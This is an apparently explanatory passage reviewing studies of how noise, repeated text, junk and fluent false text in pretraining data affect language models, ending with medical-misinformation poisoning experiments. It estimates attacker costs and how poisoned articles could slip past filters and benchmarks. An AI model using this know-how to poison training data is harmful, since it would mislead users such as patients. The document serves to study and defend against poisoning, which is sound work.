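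According to the theory, more predictable noise should do less harm, because a higher p_n raises the threshold. To test this, the researchers trained another model with 5% noise drawn from a bell curve, so that about 95% of the noise came from only 2,000 neighbouring entries in the token list. As predicted, this model had a lower loss on clean text than the one trained with 5% ordinary noise.

The noisy models did better than the clean one on text from arXiv and Wikipedia, which surprised Ru and colleagues. The clean model may have overfitted OpenWebText after so many passes over it, and the noise may have limited this. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering (2026)* goes further and finds that language models can do best when their training data isn't filtered. That would make sense if a good enough model can ignore bad text on its own.

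### Whether noise hurts later tasks

Ru and colleagues also warn that noise can damage performance on later tasks even when the loss barely changes. To test this, they took each model's internal features and trained a small classifier to use them on four tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They tried a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted features, and a small neural network. These are the average accuracies, without the remedy that the paper proposes:

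| Noise in pretraining | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16% | 71.02% |
| 1% | 71.28% | 71.55% |
| 5% | 71.13% | 70.93% |
| 20% | 71.26% | 71.26% |
| 5%, bell curve | 69.78% | 71.08% |

Ordinary noise made no visible difference, and the model with 20% noise scored slightly above the clean one in both columns. Accuracy fell noticeably only with Gaussian noise and a linear classifier. The largest drop was from 49.2% to 46.2%, on a test of rating film reviews on a finer scale. The small neural network recovered the difference, so the useful information was still in the model, but in a form that a linear classifier couldn't use as well.

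The bell-curve model had a lower loss than the model with 5% ordinary noise but gave the worst linear result. The table therefore supports the claim that loss can be misleading, but not a general warning about random noise.

Better evidence of harm comes from Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*. They replaced whole 2,048-token training sequences with random tokens, then tested the models on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context. For a model with a billion parameters, perplexity rose from 114 with clean data to 130 at 5% noise and 160 at 15%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by 0.13 and 0.34 nats over clean data.

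These effects are large. If the noise had only displaced good text, the Chinchilla formula would predict rises of about 0.02 and 0.05 nats in average loss. However, LAMBADA is a harder test than ordinary text, and the training was very short. It used 1.6 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, compared with twenty for Chinchilla. A model at that stage is probably still learning to use long contexts, so lost steps may matter more than they would later. The results at 160 million parameters are less alarming. Perplexity was 405 with both clean data and 10% noise, and reached 797 only at 50%.

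Guo and colleagues were mainly testing a defence. Before pretraining, they trained the larger model on 65 million tokens of artificial sequences generated by randomly initialised neural networks of an older type. With 15% noise, this model reached a perplexity of 94, which was better than the larger model achieved on clean data without the extra training. So at this scale, a small change to the start of training can matter more than a substantial amount of noise.

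Guo and colleagues also looked at attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token counts when the model predicts the next one. In unprepared models, corrupted tokens drew increasingly on earlier corrupted tokens. This is roughly what we would expect if models recognise noise by the noise before it. They regard this pattern as harmful, and their preparation reduced it.

### What a noised document costs

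Subramanyam and colleagues tried to turn such effects into a general formula. They trained a small model, with roughly 100 million parameters by its published configuration, on 0.1, 1 and 10 billion tokens of C4. For each amount of data they used seven noise levels, from none to half of the documents, and trained three models per combination, which makes 63 runs. They then fitted an extended version of the Chinchilla formula:

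L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

Data quality, Q, is the share of documents without noise. With clean data, Q is 1 and the formula is the ordinary Chinchilla one. The fit gave β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401.

Since γ is well below 1, the paper concludes that effective data shrinks more slowly than quality. But γ measures the effect on the loss, not on the data. To get effective data, rewrite the denominator:

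D^β Q^γ = (D × Q^(γ/β))^β

The part in brackets is the effective data. With the fitted values, γ/β is 1.01, so effective data is very nearly D × Q. If a tenth of the documents contain noise, the model does about as well as if somebody had deleted that tenth. The paper's own appendix has the same relation between the exponents. (For translation models, which the researchers also tested, γ/β is about 0.7, so those really were more tolerant.)

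This is much milder than the classical result for yes-or-no labels, where mislabeling a tenth of the data has the same effect as losing over a third of it. But the researchers replaced only half of the tokens in each "noised" document with random ones, so a fit of D × Q means that the intact half was worth almost nothing. Counted by tokens, the poison rate was half the share of noised documents, so each corrupted token removed about two tokens' worth of data.

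The formula also fits less well where it matters most, at the largest amount of data. The rises below are averages over three runs, in nats:

| Training tokens | Rise with 10% of documents noised | Rise with 50% noised | Formula's prediction for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 0.058 | 0.298 | 0.310 |
| 1 billion | 0.017 | 0.129 | 0.125 |
| 10 billion | 0.009 | 0.087 | 0.050 |

At 10 billion tokens, noising half the documents did about 70% more harm than the formula predicts. Based on a curve through the three clean results, the effective data was about half of the total in the first two rows, as expected, but only about a third in the last. This estimate is rough because it relies on only three points. The extra harm may occur because a small model with plenty of data runs short of capacity, and handling the noise uses some of it.

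### Whether more data always helps

Under this formula, enough additional data makes up for any amount of noise. Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, argue that this can't be right when the noise has destroyed information, and propose a formula with an extra term:

L = A/N^α + (B/D^β) × ρ^(−ν) + E + κ(1 − ρ)^μ

Here ρ is the share of the useful information that survives in the data, and ν, κ and μ are fitted constants. The last term doesn't depend on D, so collecting more data doesn't reduce it. In a test on noisy hospital measurements with ρ at 0.5, the loss levelled off at 3.78. This formula predicted that figure almost exactly, while the one from Subramanyam and colleagues predicted 1.98.

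The test, however, used data that was degraded throughout. If every blood pressure reading is blurred, a million more blurred readings won't restore the detail. Web poisoning leaves most documents intact, and a bigger crawl adds more intact ones. By the bound for a perfectly learned mixture, making half the documents noise would add at most about 0.002 nats per token to the loss on an average C4 page of 400 tokens. The extra loss therefore shouldn't matter much for random noise, though it might for poison that a model can't distinguish from real text.

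### The dose at 15 trillion tokens

FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens, a reasonable size for a large training run. If adding a share of noise has the same effect as losing that share of the data, the Chinchilla formula gives the rise in held-out loss. The middle column uses the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, and the last column uses the constants printed in the original Chinchilla paper, which Subramanyam and colleagues also quote.

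| Share of data lost to noise | Rise in nats, corrected constants | Rise in nats, original constants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 10% | 0.0012 | 0.0025 |
| 25% | 0.0035 | 0.0070 |
| 50% | 0.0091 | 0.0180 |

Noise would have to ruin about half of the dataset to raise the loss by 0.01 nats, or a third with the original constants. Noise inside otherwise good documents would do more harm, since poisoning 1% of the tokens could ruin 2% of the documents and double the effect.

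This is a long extrapolation. The noise experiments used a tiny model and stopped at 10 billion tokens, and 15 trillion is 1,500 times as many. The Chinchilla runs went up to only 500 billion tokens. The smaller figures would also be hard to check. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, built a formula that accounts for data quality and repetition, and predicted the loss of runs with up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens with an average error of 0.15%. That is excellent, but at a loss of 2 nats it amounts to 0.003 nats, which is more than the predicted harm from 10% noise.

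But the conclusion would hold even if the true harm were ten times what the table shows, because 1% noise would still raise the loss by only about a thousandth of a nat.

### How harm changes with the poison rate

For small doses, the table assumes that harm is proportional to the poison rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, tested how the two are related. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens, and inserted either gibberish or French replies, both in the form of chatbot conversations with a trigger. They measured poison in tokens and compared each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same design and training budget. The relative rise in clean perplexity, Δ, approximately followed

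Δ = C × ε^a

where ε is the poison rate. When a is 1, a tenth of the poison does a tenth of the harm. When a is 2, it does a hundredth.

A simple argument suggests that a should be 2. If training has found the best parameters for clean text, the loss is flat around them. A little poison moves the parameters a distance proportional to ε, and the loss rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove this under standard smoothness conditions, but the exponents they measured were not whole numbers. They hypothesize that this is because real training stops while many things are only partly learned, so the model never reaches the best parameters.

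For gibberish, both C and a increased with model size by the end of the planned training. A higher C means more harm at any given rate, but a higher a makes the harm shrink faster as the rate falls, so the trend doesn't show that bigger models are more vulnerable to small doses such as 0.1% poison. An outsider is likely to reach only very low rates, where Halder and colleagues caution that the relationship may not hold.

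### Noise that makes training fail

The results above assume that training runs to the end. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether noise can make a run break down. The study used the largest models in any of these random-token experiments, with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, but trained each on only about 5 billion tokens. It counted a run as failed if the loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous best for at least 600 steps. Each setting was repeated with 20 random starts, and no run on clean data failed.

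With enough noise, some runs failed, and how many depended heavily on the type of noise. Ru and colleagues had drawn their noise from the full list of tokens, which was one of the safer choices. Noise made from only five different tokens caused far more failures, almost regardless of which five were used. Inserting noise between the real tokens of a document was worse than overwriting them.

Larger models failed more often, mainly because they had more layers. A model with 2.5 billion parameters and 35 layers failed in 15% of runs at 5% noise. This is the only result here in which random noise did serious damage at a fairly low rate.

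One remedy is QK-layernorm, a small change to the model's design that rescales the numbers used in attention so that they can't grow out of control. In tests on a model with 540 million parameters, it prevented every failure, even at 70% noise, where all 20 runs had failed without it. Zhang and colleagues also found that high attention scores can warn of failure. By step 1,000, the largest scores had passed about 1,800 in settings prone to noise failures, while failures from training too fast came with scores above 4,000. A developer could use this difference to tell whether the data was at fault.

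An outsider would struggle to cause such a failure anyway. The noise in these experiments ran through every document, so an attacker would have to alter nearly every page in the crawl. Reaching 5% of tokens would also take about fifty times as much poison as comments could deliver at most, and the repetition rules remove long strings of the same five tokens.

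## Repeated, junk and low-quality web text

Random tokens do little damage, probably because a model can recognise them within a few words and they contain almost nothing to learn. Text that a model can learn, or can't distinguish from useful text, may do more damage. The best-measured example is ordinary text repeated too many times.

### Repeating a small part of the data

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In the main runs, 90% of the tokens were unique, and the other 10% came from repeating a small sample of the same kind of text. The sample ranged from a fairly large one repeated a few times to a tiny one repeated thousands of times.

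A model with 800 million parameters did worst when a 100-million-token sample appeared 100 times in its training data. Its held-out loss was then about as high as that of a model half its size. A few repeats did little harm. Very large numbers of repeats did less harm than 100, but they still had an effect. At about 1,200 repeats, a model with a billion parameters performed like one 20% smaller.

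Halving a model of this size raises its loss by roughly 0.2 nats according to the paper, or 0.1 according to the Chinchilla formula. By the same formula, deleting a tenth of the training text raises loss by only 0.008 nats, so the repeated tokens did roughly 12 to 25 times as much harm as missing ones. That is much worse than random noise, but well short of the 360 times that comment spam would need at its ceiling of 0.1% of tokens. The harm also shrank faster than the share of repeated tokens. When repeats made up 3% of tokens, the worst case was equivalent to making the model about 15% smaller.

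Repeated data damages a model's ability to copy text more than average loss suggests. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by giving models a paragraph from a Harry Potter novel eleven times in a row, which should make the later copies easy to predict. Models trained with 3% repeated data did as badly on this test as models a third of their size. When "Potters" came up again near the end of a passage, a very small model trained on unique text gave the correct ending after "Pot" a probability above 97%, while one trained on repeated text gave it less than 4%.

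An 800-million-parameter model that had performed like one a tenth of its size recovered considerably after further training on fresh Python code, but it still did worse at Python than a model that had skipped the first stage of training.

### The cost of memorising

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model spends part of its capacity on memorising the repeated text. Their arithmetic shows why training would favour this. Suppose that memorising the repeated tenth brings its loss down to zero, but leaves the model only as good as one half its size on everything else, so that its loss there rises from 2.0 to 2.2 nats. The average training loss is then

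0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly lower than the original 2.0, so training moves towards it even though the model gets worse on any text it hasn't memorised. In the experiments, the damage peaked around when the loss on the repeated text approached zero, so a developer who suspects the problem can check for that.

The number of repeats that does the most harm falls as models grow. Extrapolating this trend suggests that repeating text only twice could harm a model with hundreds of billions of parameters if it trained on just 100 billion tokens. Real models of that size train for much longer, which should reduce the damage.

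Newer work gives a formula for the simpler case in which a developer reuses the whole dataset. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, going over the data up to 16 times. The simplest version of their formula adds one term to the Chinchilla law:

L = A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + E + P × R × N/U

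U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes over them, and P is a fitted constant. Each extra pass still helps through the second term, as new data would, but adds a penalty through the last term. The penalty is larger for big models and small datasets. In the fullest version, each pass also adds a larger penalty than the one before.

Part of the harm can be avoided with stronger weight decay, a training setting that keeps pulling a model's parameters towards zero. Lovelace and colleagues found that using ten times the standard amount reduced P by about 70%. They didn't test whether it also helps when only a small part of the data repeats.

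Deduplication is the obvious defence, though some datasets keep many copies. A page can appear up to 96 times in FineWeb and 100 times in DCLM, and both figures are close to the number of repeats that most harmed the 800-million-parameter model. But to fill a tenth of FineWeb with pages that appear 96 times each, an attacker would have had to keep about 26 million pages of 600 tokens online through every snapshot since 2013, and all of them would have had to pass the filters. Developers are more likely to cause this harm by reusing favourite sources, and Hernandez and colleagues specifically warn about Wikipedia and books.

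### Junk facts

Text that never repeats can also do harm. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge models can store by training them on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. The models stored about 2 bits of this information per parameter when each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in different wording, and about 1 bit per parameter when each had appeared 100 times.

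The researchers then mixed in junk until it made up seven-eighths of the tokens. In most runs the junk was biographies of 100 million other people, so many that a typical one was unlikely to appear even once. They trained for longer so that each useful fact still appeared the same number of times. The table compares each model's capacity for the useful facts with that of a model that saw each of them 100 times and no junk.

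| Junk biographies | Appearances of each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | 20 times lower |
| 100 million people | 300 | 3 times lower |
| 100 million people | 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| 1,000 people | 100 | Unchanged |
| 100 million people, useful text labelled | 100 | 2 times lower |
| 100 million people, useful text labelled | 300 | Unchanged |

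The 1.3-fold loss of capacity in the fourth row is too low, because 1,000 appearances without junk would have roughly doubled the capacity. The like-for-like loss is closer to 2.6-fold.

Allen-Zhu and Li describe these losses as slower learning of the useful facts. The junk was added without displacing any useful text, and the model learned almost none of it, so the losses don't come from missing text or used-up capacity. Learning probably slows because the two kinds of biography look the same. A sentence like "She was born in Princeton" doesn't show whether the fact will come up again, so each junk biography adjusts the same parameters that are supposed to hold the useful ones.

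The experiment differs greatly from training on a web crawl. It tested no junk share below seven-eighths of the tokens, while an attacker might supply only 0.1%. The models had at most about half a billion parameters, and a larger one might separate the two kinds of text better. Capacity for rarely mentioned facts is also a narrower measure than held-out loss, but users would notice a drop in it when they asked about, for example, a minor composer or a small town.

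### Why repetition was harmless here

Repetition did severe damage in one study but none in the other, where biographies of the same 1,000 people made up seven-eighths of what the model trained on. The amount of distinct text seems to explain the difference.

A rough calculation combines the two papers. A loss of 2 nats per token is about 2.9 bits, so that is how much a model must store per token to memorise text perfectly. At 1 to 2 bits per parameter, a model with 800 million parameters holds 0.8 to 1.6 billion bits. The table applies this to three ways of filling a tenth of a 100-billion-token run:

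| Repeated sample | Bits needed to memorise it | Share of the model's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion tokens, 2 times | 14 billion | At least 9 times too much |
| 100 million tokens, 100 times | 290 million | 18–36% |
| 10 million tokens, 1,000 times | 29 million | 2–4% |

The first sample is far too big for the model to memorise, and the third takes up little of its capacity. The damage was greatest with the second, which the model can memorise only by using a large part of its capacity.

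The details of 1,000 invented people take up less than 100,000 bits, under a thousandth of what even a 100-million-parameter model can hold. The model can learn them with little of its capacity, after which it learns little more from them and they hardly affect anything else. An attacker who publishes the same few pages a million times would therefore probably achieve very little, even if deduplication failed.

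### Labelling the source

Labeling the useful biographies removed most of the damage from junk facts, as the last two rows of the biography table show. Allen-Zhu and Li put one special token at the start of every useful biography and left the junk unmarked. The model learned from training alone to prioritize storing the facts that followed the token.

A developer could do something similar by putting each page's domain name at the top of its text. The model might then learn that pages from wikipedia.org contain facts that recur elsewhere, while pages from some spam site don't. The developer doesn't have to judge which sites are good, so this takes much less work than checking facts.

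Labeling text with its domain name would work less well against some of the ways poisoned text gets into a training set. A comment under the retired mechanic's brake article would carry the mechanic's domain name, and anyone who buys a lapsed domain gets its label too. The experiment also used a single label for all the useful text, but the web has millions of sites, and many have too few pages for a model to learn much about them.

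### Junk tweets and finished models

The most widely known claim about junk text comes from *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which continued training four finished chat models on posts from Twitter, now called X. One version of the experiment defined junk as posts under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, shares and replies, and compared them with posts over 100 tokens that had none. The other version ignored popularity and used a language model to sort posts by content, counting clickbait, conspiracy theories and boasting as junk.

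Each model trained for three passes over about 1.2 million tokens of posts, then had brief instruction tuning. The scores here are for Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The science questions come from a school-level test, and the model was prompted to reason step by step. The long-text test requires the model to find information in a long passage.

| Share of junk posts | Science questions (short, popular junk) | Long-text test (short, popular junk) | Science questions (junk by content) |
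|---|---|---|---|
| No training on posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 |

When the data consisted only of short, popular posts, the science score fell 15 points below the comparison group. When this junk made up 20% of the data, the science score fell by less than a point and the long-text score didn't change. Junk chosen by content didn't visibly lower the science score until it made up all of the data.

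Other models' scores fell less. On the same science questions, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B dropped from 88.0 to 83.5 when the training data was all junk, and Qwen 3 4B dropped from 90.3 to 86.4. Llama 3 70B lost 5 points on a version of the test without the reasoning prompt. That loss, however, was measured against the original model, so some of it may come from training on tweets of any kind.

In most of its wrong answers, the junk-trained Llama model gave no reasoning before the answer. This looks partly like a change in response style, which would make sense after training on very short posts. When Xing and colleagues had a stronger model point out the faults, the skipped reasoning fell to roughly its original level within six rounds. More training helped less, and even with ten times as much instruction tuning, the science score stayed about 17 points below the original model's. The researchers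 conclude that the damage lasts, although they tried only a few million tokens of repair training, which is very little for a model of this kind.

The result is little evidence about the effect of a small share of junk in pretraining. Llama 3 8B had already trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the posts, counting all three passes, amounted to about one four-millionth of that. If they had been mixed evenly into the original run, they would almost certainly have had no measurable effect. They mattered because the model trained on them last, with little or nothing else to offset them. The effect also depended on the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the parameters. When the researchers cut it to a tenth of its usual value, the long-text gap between all junk and no junk shrank from 19 points to 4.

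The study is more relevant to a company that keeps updating a finished model with fresh social media posts. Such a company might train on a few million tokens at a time, and an outsider could plausibly supply a noticeable share of them. But a 20% share barely changed reasoning or long-text scores in this experiment.

### What ordinary web junk costs

A developer who skipped filtering would train on huge amounts of adverts, menus and keyword lists. Comparisons of filtered and unfiltered crawls show roughly how much this hurts model performance. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens, taken either straight from the crawl or after applying a blocklist, a language filter and basic quality rules. Models trained on the filtered text had clearly better test scores, and each later step improved scores a little more.

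The largest gains came from selecting educational pages. After 350 billion tokens, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 33% for one trained on ordinary FineWeb. On a set of school science questions, it scored 57%, compared with 46%. The FineWeb-Edu model was also better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but the ordinary FineWeb model was generally better at predicting Reddit posts and general web pages.

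DCLM's experiments with larger models allow a rough estimate of how much low-quality text lowers test scores. Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. The average test score was 36.9 with text that had passed only the rules and deduplication, and 41.0 with the best 10% of that text, as judged by their classifier. In a separate pair of runs on the finished dataset, doubling the amount of training raised the score by 4.8 points. Leaving in the 90% that the classifier would reject therefore lowers the score by 4.1 points, slightly less than halving the training does.

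A 4-point drop is surprisingly small. If the rejected pages had been worthless, the model would have had only a tenth as much useful text, and by the same measure its score might have fallen by about 16 points. The model evidently still learns something from most of the pages a quality filter discards.

### When poor text helps

These comparisons also favour filtering because they assume an unlimited supply of good text. DCLM's 7-billion-parameter models trained on 138 billion tokens chosen from a pool of nearly 8 trillion, so even a strict filter left enough text. Strict filtering has less of an advantage when a developer has more computing power than data and has to reuse the text that remains.

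*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compares models trained on raw and filtered web text. Researchers at Stanford took a random 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, from a simple English filter that kept 28% of the tokens to DCLM's full pipeline, which kept 2%. They trained models of different sizes for up to 100 billion tokens, repeating the same text many times. With little computing power, the raw crawl gave the worst results. For models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training, it gave better results than all five filtered versions. The researchers measured loss on three fairly clean datasets, including FineWeb-Edu, so the raw crawl's advantage didn't come merely from preparing the models for junk.

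The shortage of filtered text presumably explains much of this, since DCLM's filter left only 14 million tokens to reuse. But the researchers found that models could learn even from very poor text. Adding web pages with their words in random order hurt a tiny model, but the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the scrambled pages than without them. The exception was when scrambled pages outnumbered normal ones eight to one, and the researchers expected even that version to catch up. Scrambled pages still show which words tend to appear together, and a large enough model can use that information without learning the scrambled word order.

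The study predicts that the unfiltered 240-trillion-token Common Crawl pool might overtake one standard filtered version only at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, around 1.7 million times what Chinchilla used. Long before that, developers may do best with looser filters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that as computing power grew, the best cut-off moved from the top 3% of pages towards the top 10% or 30%, depending on the dataset.

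Whether filtering appears to help also depends on the measure used. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that classifier filtering raises test scores without necessarily making a model better at predicting high-quality text. This may partly explain why strict filtering gives better test scores in DCLM, while no filtering can give lower losses in the Stanford study.

Rewriting poor pages can also make them useful for training. *Recycling the Web* (2025) used a language model to rewrite low-quality documents and mixed the results with good original text. Compared with training on filtered web text alone, this raised average test scores by 1.0 point for models with 1 billion parameters, 1.3 for 3 billion and 2.5 for 7 billion. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), replacing half of the high-quality text with rewritten low-quality text raised scores by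 1.17 points.

This recycling could also let a hostile page that fails the quality filter reach the training set, often with its claims intact. In *Recycling the Web*, about 82% of the added text came from documents that would otherwise have been discarded.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that models trained with more toxic text produced more of it at first, but also represented toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to remove afterwards. Too much toxic text seemed to reverse the benefit.

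Crude junk is therefore an unpromising way to attack a large model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* acknowledges that one kind of text could be harmful, false content that looks just like good writing, but reports finding no large amounts of it in Common Crawl.

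## Fluent text that is false and code that is subtly broken

A well-written article that gives the wrong direction for turning a bicycle's brake adjuster can get through the whole curation pipeline, and the error will often survive rewriting. Unlike random tokens, the article also has no feature that would cause the model to learn less from it than from a correct one.

The harm barely affects held-out loss. Suppose half the articles about this repair said "clockwise" where they should say "anticlockwise". A model that learned this mixture perfectly would give the wrong answer half the time to cyclists who asked about brakes. It would give the right word half the probability it otherwise would, so the loss on that word would rise by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Averaged over a 600-token article, that is about 0.001 nats per token, and the loss on articles about other subjects wouldn't change.

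### Random errors and consistent errors

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours correct answers when the data contradicts itself. The training data included 5,000 program-generated problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

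In one version of the data, the errors were random. A step that should end in 2x + 15 might end in 2x + 11, and the next problem would contain an unrelated error. In the other version, every problem of a given type followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

Krestnikov then measured how much probability the trained model gave to the correct solution, compared with every wrong solution that the program could have written:

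share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong solutions)

A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. The middle column below counts only the one wrong solution that was in the data.

| Parameters | Random errors, all wrong solutions counted | Random errors, one wrong solution counted | Consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
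| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model slightly favoured correct solutions over ones with random errors. No model, at any size, favoured correct solutions over ones that followed a consistent false rule. The figures in the last column fall slightly below 50% mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and the models assign higher probability to shorter strings.

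The smallest models spread probability over wrong solutions absent from their training data, so their low scores don't mean that they preferred errors. In a related test with no errors in the training data, a 3.5-million-parameter model gave the correct solution only 64% probability, while an 86-million-parameter model gave it 99.7%.

Larger models, with 418 million to 3.1 billion parameters, behaved much the same. The correct solution's share was 54–57% against random errors and 49–51% against errors that followed a consistent rule. When the errors varied but followed a learnable pattern, its share was 43–45%. This could mean that the model had moved towards the false solutions, or just that it had become less sure of the correct one, which still beat the particular error in the training data by nearly two to one.

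The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a calculation and left the later steps correct. With this rule, the model favored the correct solution 55.6% of the time at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so it remains unclear which consistent errors a model will resist.

### The explanation that Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the paper argued that models favour the truth because it compresses better. One correct rule explains thousands of correct solutions, while each random error has to be memorised separately. By this account, the more complicated a false system is, the more strongly models should favour the truth over it.

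The main evidence came from data with several competing false rules. With one false rule, the model ranked the correct solution above a wrong one 47% of the time. With two rules, chosen at random for each problem, it did so 79% of the time. But a model that gives 50% probability to the correct solution and 25% to each of two wrong ones will always rank the correct one higher, even though the wrong ones are just as likely in total. When Krestnikov added up the probability of all the wrong solutions, the correct solution's share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two.

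A second experiment complicated a single false rule by having it store up to 64 constants instead of one. As before, the preference for truth seemed to grow, but the growth disappeared once all the possible wrong solutions were counted. The latest version withdraws the claim that preference depends on complexity, along with claims that consistent errors do worse than chance and that the effect appears at every model size. It keeps compression in the title and as the motivation for the work, but no longer presents it as a finding.

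These are small experiments on artificial data. Half of all the solutions were wrong, every error had a correct counterpart in the same format, and the main models were about a thousandth the size of Chinchilla. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. A test on Wikipedia paragraphs gave a similar result for consistent errors. Half the paragraphs in the training mixture had consistent substitutions, such as every "France" changed to "Japan", and the trained models chose the true version 46–49% of the time. The results for random substitutions could not be interpreted because there were too many possible false paragraphs.

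### How correct text outvotes errors

Splitting probability among different errors spoiled the early measurements, but it still helps the person using the model. A chatbot that gives its most likely answer can be right even if most of its probability is on wrong answers, as long as those answers differ from one another. With four different errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 36% of the probability and divided the rest among about eight possible errors.

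The effect also appeared when the models wrote their own solutions. Models with 86 million parameters solved 53% of test problems when trained on equal numbers of correct solutions and random errors, compared with 35% when trained on a consistent false rule.

For consistent errors, the outcome depends on which version is more common. These results are from the smallest model:

| Share of solutions that followed the false rule | How often the model preferred the false solution |
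|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 90% |

Presumably the reverse also holds, so a false rule that appears in a fifth of the solutions would win only about a tenth of the time.

A model that has already learned a fact is somewhat harder to corrupt with false text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models on statements about 52 facts, such as which animal runs fastest. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the statements were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, did worst, at about 64%.

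The changes tended to come suddenly after a long stable period. In the runs with only false statements, a shift was visible after about 100,000 tokens. That is very little text, but it contained nothing except the 52 facts, so these runs resemble a careless update to a finished model more than a small amount of poisoned text in a web crawl.

### Medical misinformation at one token in 100,000

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment with false text in pretraining data. The researchers simulated an attack by replacing some of the tokens in The Pile with medical misinformation, then compared models trained on the corrupted and clean versions. According to Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, a repost of a news report, the misinformation came from 150,000 articles that the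 researchers generated with an OpenAI chatbot.

Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens was enough to make a model more likely to repeat medical errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions on prompts designed to provoke them. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, another repost, reports that for vaccine misinformation, over 10% of answers contained wrong information when 0.01% of the data was false, and over 7% were harmful at 0.001%. Cutting the false data to a tenth therefore removed less than a third of the bad answers. Either the effect levels off quickly, or models trained on clean data already make many of these errors.

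*Data poisoning a threat to medical LLMs* reports that the poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, including MedQA, a set of exam-style questions, and a test based on research papers. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical data also scored close to clean versions on three medical benchmarks. A benchmark can miss this damage because few of its questions touch the planted claims. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 review, concludes that developers can't rely on benchmark scores as their main evidence of safety.

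Kowatek quotes an estimate that an attacker could poison a model like Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, with about 40,000 articles written by a chatbot for under $100. But this covers only the writing. The experiment put its false text directly into the dataset, while a real attacker would have to get it crawled and past the filters. If only 5% of the articles reached the training set, as with ordinary pages in Dolma 3, the attacker would have to publish 800,000 of them. Fewer might be enough if the articles were well written.

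As a defence, Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. In their test, the check caught 91.9% of harmful content, and roughly one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team works, the check runs almost in real time on ordinary consumer hardware. It leaves the model itself unchanged and needs a reliable database of the subject. Medicine has several such databases, but few other subjects are as well catalogued.

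### Whether damage to one subject is general damage

Poisoning is usually considered indiscriminate only if the damage spreads beyond the subject attacked or the attacker covers a great many subjects. An attack that makes a model unreliable about vaccines doesn't qualify if the model still writes, translates and does arithmetic as well as before.

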